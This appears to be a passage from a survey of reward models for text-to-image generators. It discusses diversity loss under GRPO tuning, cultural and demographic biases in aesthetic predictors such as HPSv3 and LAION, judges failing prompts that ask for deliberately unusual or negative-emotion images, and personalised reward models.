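Neither method prevents most of the loss of variety caused by training. DRIFT prevented about a fifth of that loss for both generators. DiverseGRPO kept more variety than plain GRPO in three of the four settings that Liu, Li and colleagues tested, but less when they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 on HPSv2 (31.5 against 33.8).

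Chen, Hu and colleagues correct the judge instead. They noticed that HPS-v2.1 overrates glossy pictures, and that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowers those scores. Their method, D²-Align, learns a similar correction as a shift in the prompt's vector, choosing the shift that makes the untuned generator's pictures score highest. Adding gloss then presumably raises the score less. FLUX trained this way reached 0.253 on style coverage and 0.412 on tone, both above the original generator. The method corrects a bias visible in individual pictures, so it may do less for a prompt like "a nurse".

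*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) also describes DisCo, a method that aims to keep several people in one picture from looking like the same person. A judge that scores single images could check this, because one picture contains all the evidence.

### Whose taste the judges learned

Training narrows a generator's output toward whatever the judge scores highly, so it matters whose taste the judge learned. According to Guo and colleagues, 89% of HPSv3's annotators were between 18 and 40. The LAION predictor reflects an even smaller group. Taylor and colleagues found that its creator treated its three sources of ratings equally because the results suited his taste.

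They also ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher. Sixty of these were Japanese woodblock prints, mostly by Hokusai and Hiroshige, and nearly all the rest were Western paintings, photographs and prints. No African, Oceanian, Native American, Islamic or Egyptian work reached 6.5.

Taylor and colleagues see an imperial gaze in this pattern. The kind of object probably explains a good part of it, as they partly acknowledge. Only one of 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts reached 6.5, and none of the 30,011 Greek and Roman ones did. The predictor gives higher scores to flat, realistic pictures, and a museum's non-Western collections contain many bowls, masks and textiles. A fairer test of cultural taste would compare paintings with paintings. Whatever the cause, the predictor will tend to mark down a picture in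 the style of an Egyptian relief, even when that is what the user wants.

The predictor's scores also affect which people appear in training data. LAION used it to filter an image collection, and among the images that scored at least 6.5, captions mentioning women were more common than expected, while captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less common.

A wider pool of voters is one remedy. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024), in *Finding the Subjective Truth*, collected more than 2 million votes from 144,292 people in 145 countries. They work for Rapidata, which sells this kind of voting. Africa was overrepresented and Asia slightly underrepresented, but the pool was far closer to the world's population than a group of photography enthusiasts. Voters answered separate questions about preference, coherence and prompt fidelity, and the rankings differed. Stable Diffusion came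 last of four generators on preference but second on coherence.

Pooling the votes still produces one average, which may suit neither of two countries with opposite tastes. A wider pool also won't remove a taste that most people share. Mannering and colleagues used the rankings from their face study to simulate a leaderboard. When they matched less attractive real photographs against more attractive generated faces, the generated faces led by 124 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of votes. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only 12 points, but the gap in attractiveness was more than three times as large in the first test. Still, a developer could probably move up such a leaderboard by making faces more attractive.

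### Asking for an ugly picture

Users sometimes want a picture that most voters would reject, such as a blurred photograph, an unsettling scene or a sad face. Guo and colleagues had judges choose between a picture made for the unusual request and a conventional one for each of their 300 rewritten captions. They used a large VLM's ratings to determine which picture fitted the request better, and these ratings agreed well with people's.

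A second test compared happy pictures with versions edited to show anger, fear or sadness, with everything else kept as similar as possible. The prompt asked for the negative emotion. The table shows how often each judge chose correctly. BLIP only matches images with text and was not trained on votes.

| Judge | Unusual style | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% | 96% | 79% | 95% |
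| ImageReward | 76.2% | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% | 19% | 32% | 44% |

HPSv3 did worse than random guessing in every column. Its backbone is far stronger than BLIP's, so the cause is probably the preferences it learned rather than an inability to interpret the prompt.

The high scores for unusual style are less impressive than they look. CLIP got 91.3%, but its published accuracy and F1 score together imply that the unusual picture was the right answer in roughly nine pairs out of ten, so a judge that always chose the unusual picture would have done about as well. Training on votes doesn't always cause the problem, since PickScore was trained on votes and got 85.1%, level with GPT-5.

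Real photographs gave a similar result. Guo and colleagues took 2,928 deliberately blurred, grainy or badly exposed pictures from a photography site and compared each with a clean generated version. Each prompt described the original effect, but HPSv3 scored the clean version 5.9 points higher on average. For pictures that imitated damaged film or similar effects, the gap was 13.2 points.

Some generators behave the same way. DanceFlux is a version of FLUX tuned on HPSv2.1 and CLIP. About 64% of the time, its picture for the unusual prompt was no closer to the request than its picture for the ordinary one. It also made happy faces more reliably than the FLUX version it started from, but angry, fearful and sad ones less reliably. Tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore had a milder effect. The model's pictures became more conventionally attractive, but it did not follow the unusual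 request significantly less often.

### Average taste as a default

A developer could reply that most people who type "a nurse" or "a country road" want an attractive picture without having to specify the lighting. When a prompt leaves the style open, the generator has to choose one, and the taste most voters share will disappoint the fewest people.

Evidence from personalised judges supports this to some extent. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) describes a model that predicts each user's own ratings. Averaged across users, it ranked 66.3% of image pairs correctly, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, which uses no information about the user. The personalised model was also better at predicting average taste, so some of the two-point gain may not come from personalisation. Both figures are low, so there is still much individual taste that neither model predicts.

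Other methods learn from a few of the user's choices. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) uses a model that infers a user's criteria from earlier choices, then judges new pictures by them without further training. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) keeps five existing scores, including CLIP, PickScore and a measure of colourfulness, and learns how much weight each user gives them. The learned weights predicted simulated users' choices better than the best single score did, but those users chose by a weighted sum of the same five scores, which is exactly the form the method assumes. Real people may care about things that none of the five scores measures.

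A personalised judge could narrow each user's pictures toward that user's past choices. Someone who once liked several watercolours might get watercolours whenever a prompt leaves the style open. Personalisation also doesn't make a set of pictures more balanced. If a hundred users each slightly prefer young female nurses, each would get them nearly every time.

Guo and colleagues accept that a general taste can be a reasonable default, but they object to one that overrides an explicit request. A generator can have a default taste and still follow requests that depart from it. The researchers used HPSv3 to score each generator's pictures for ordinary quality. DanceFlux's pictures for the unusual prompts scored only 1.1 points below its pictures for the ordinary ones. For Google's Nano Banana, the gap was 9.4 points, so that model makes conventionally attractive pictures by default and much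 less attractive ones when the user asks for them.
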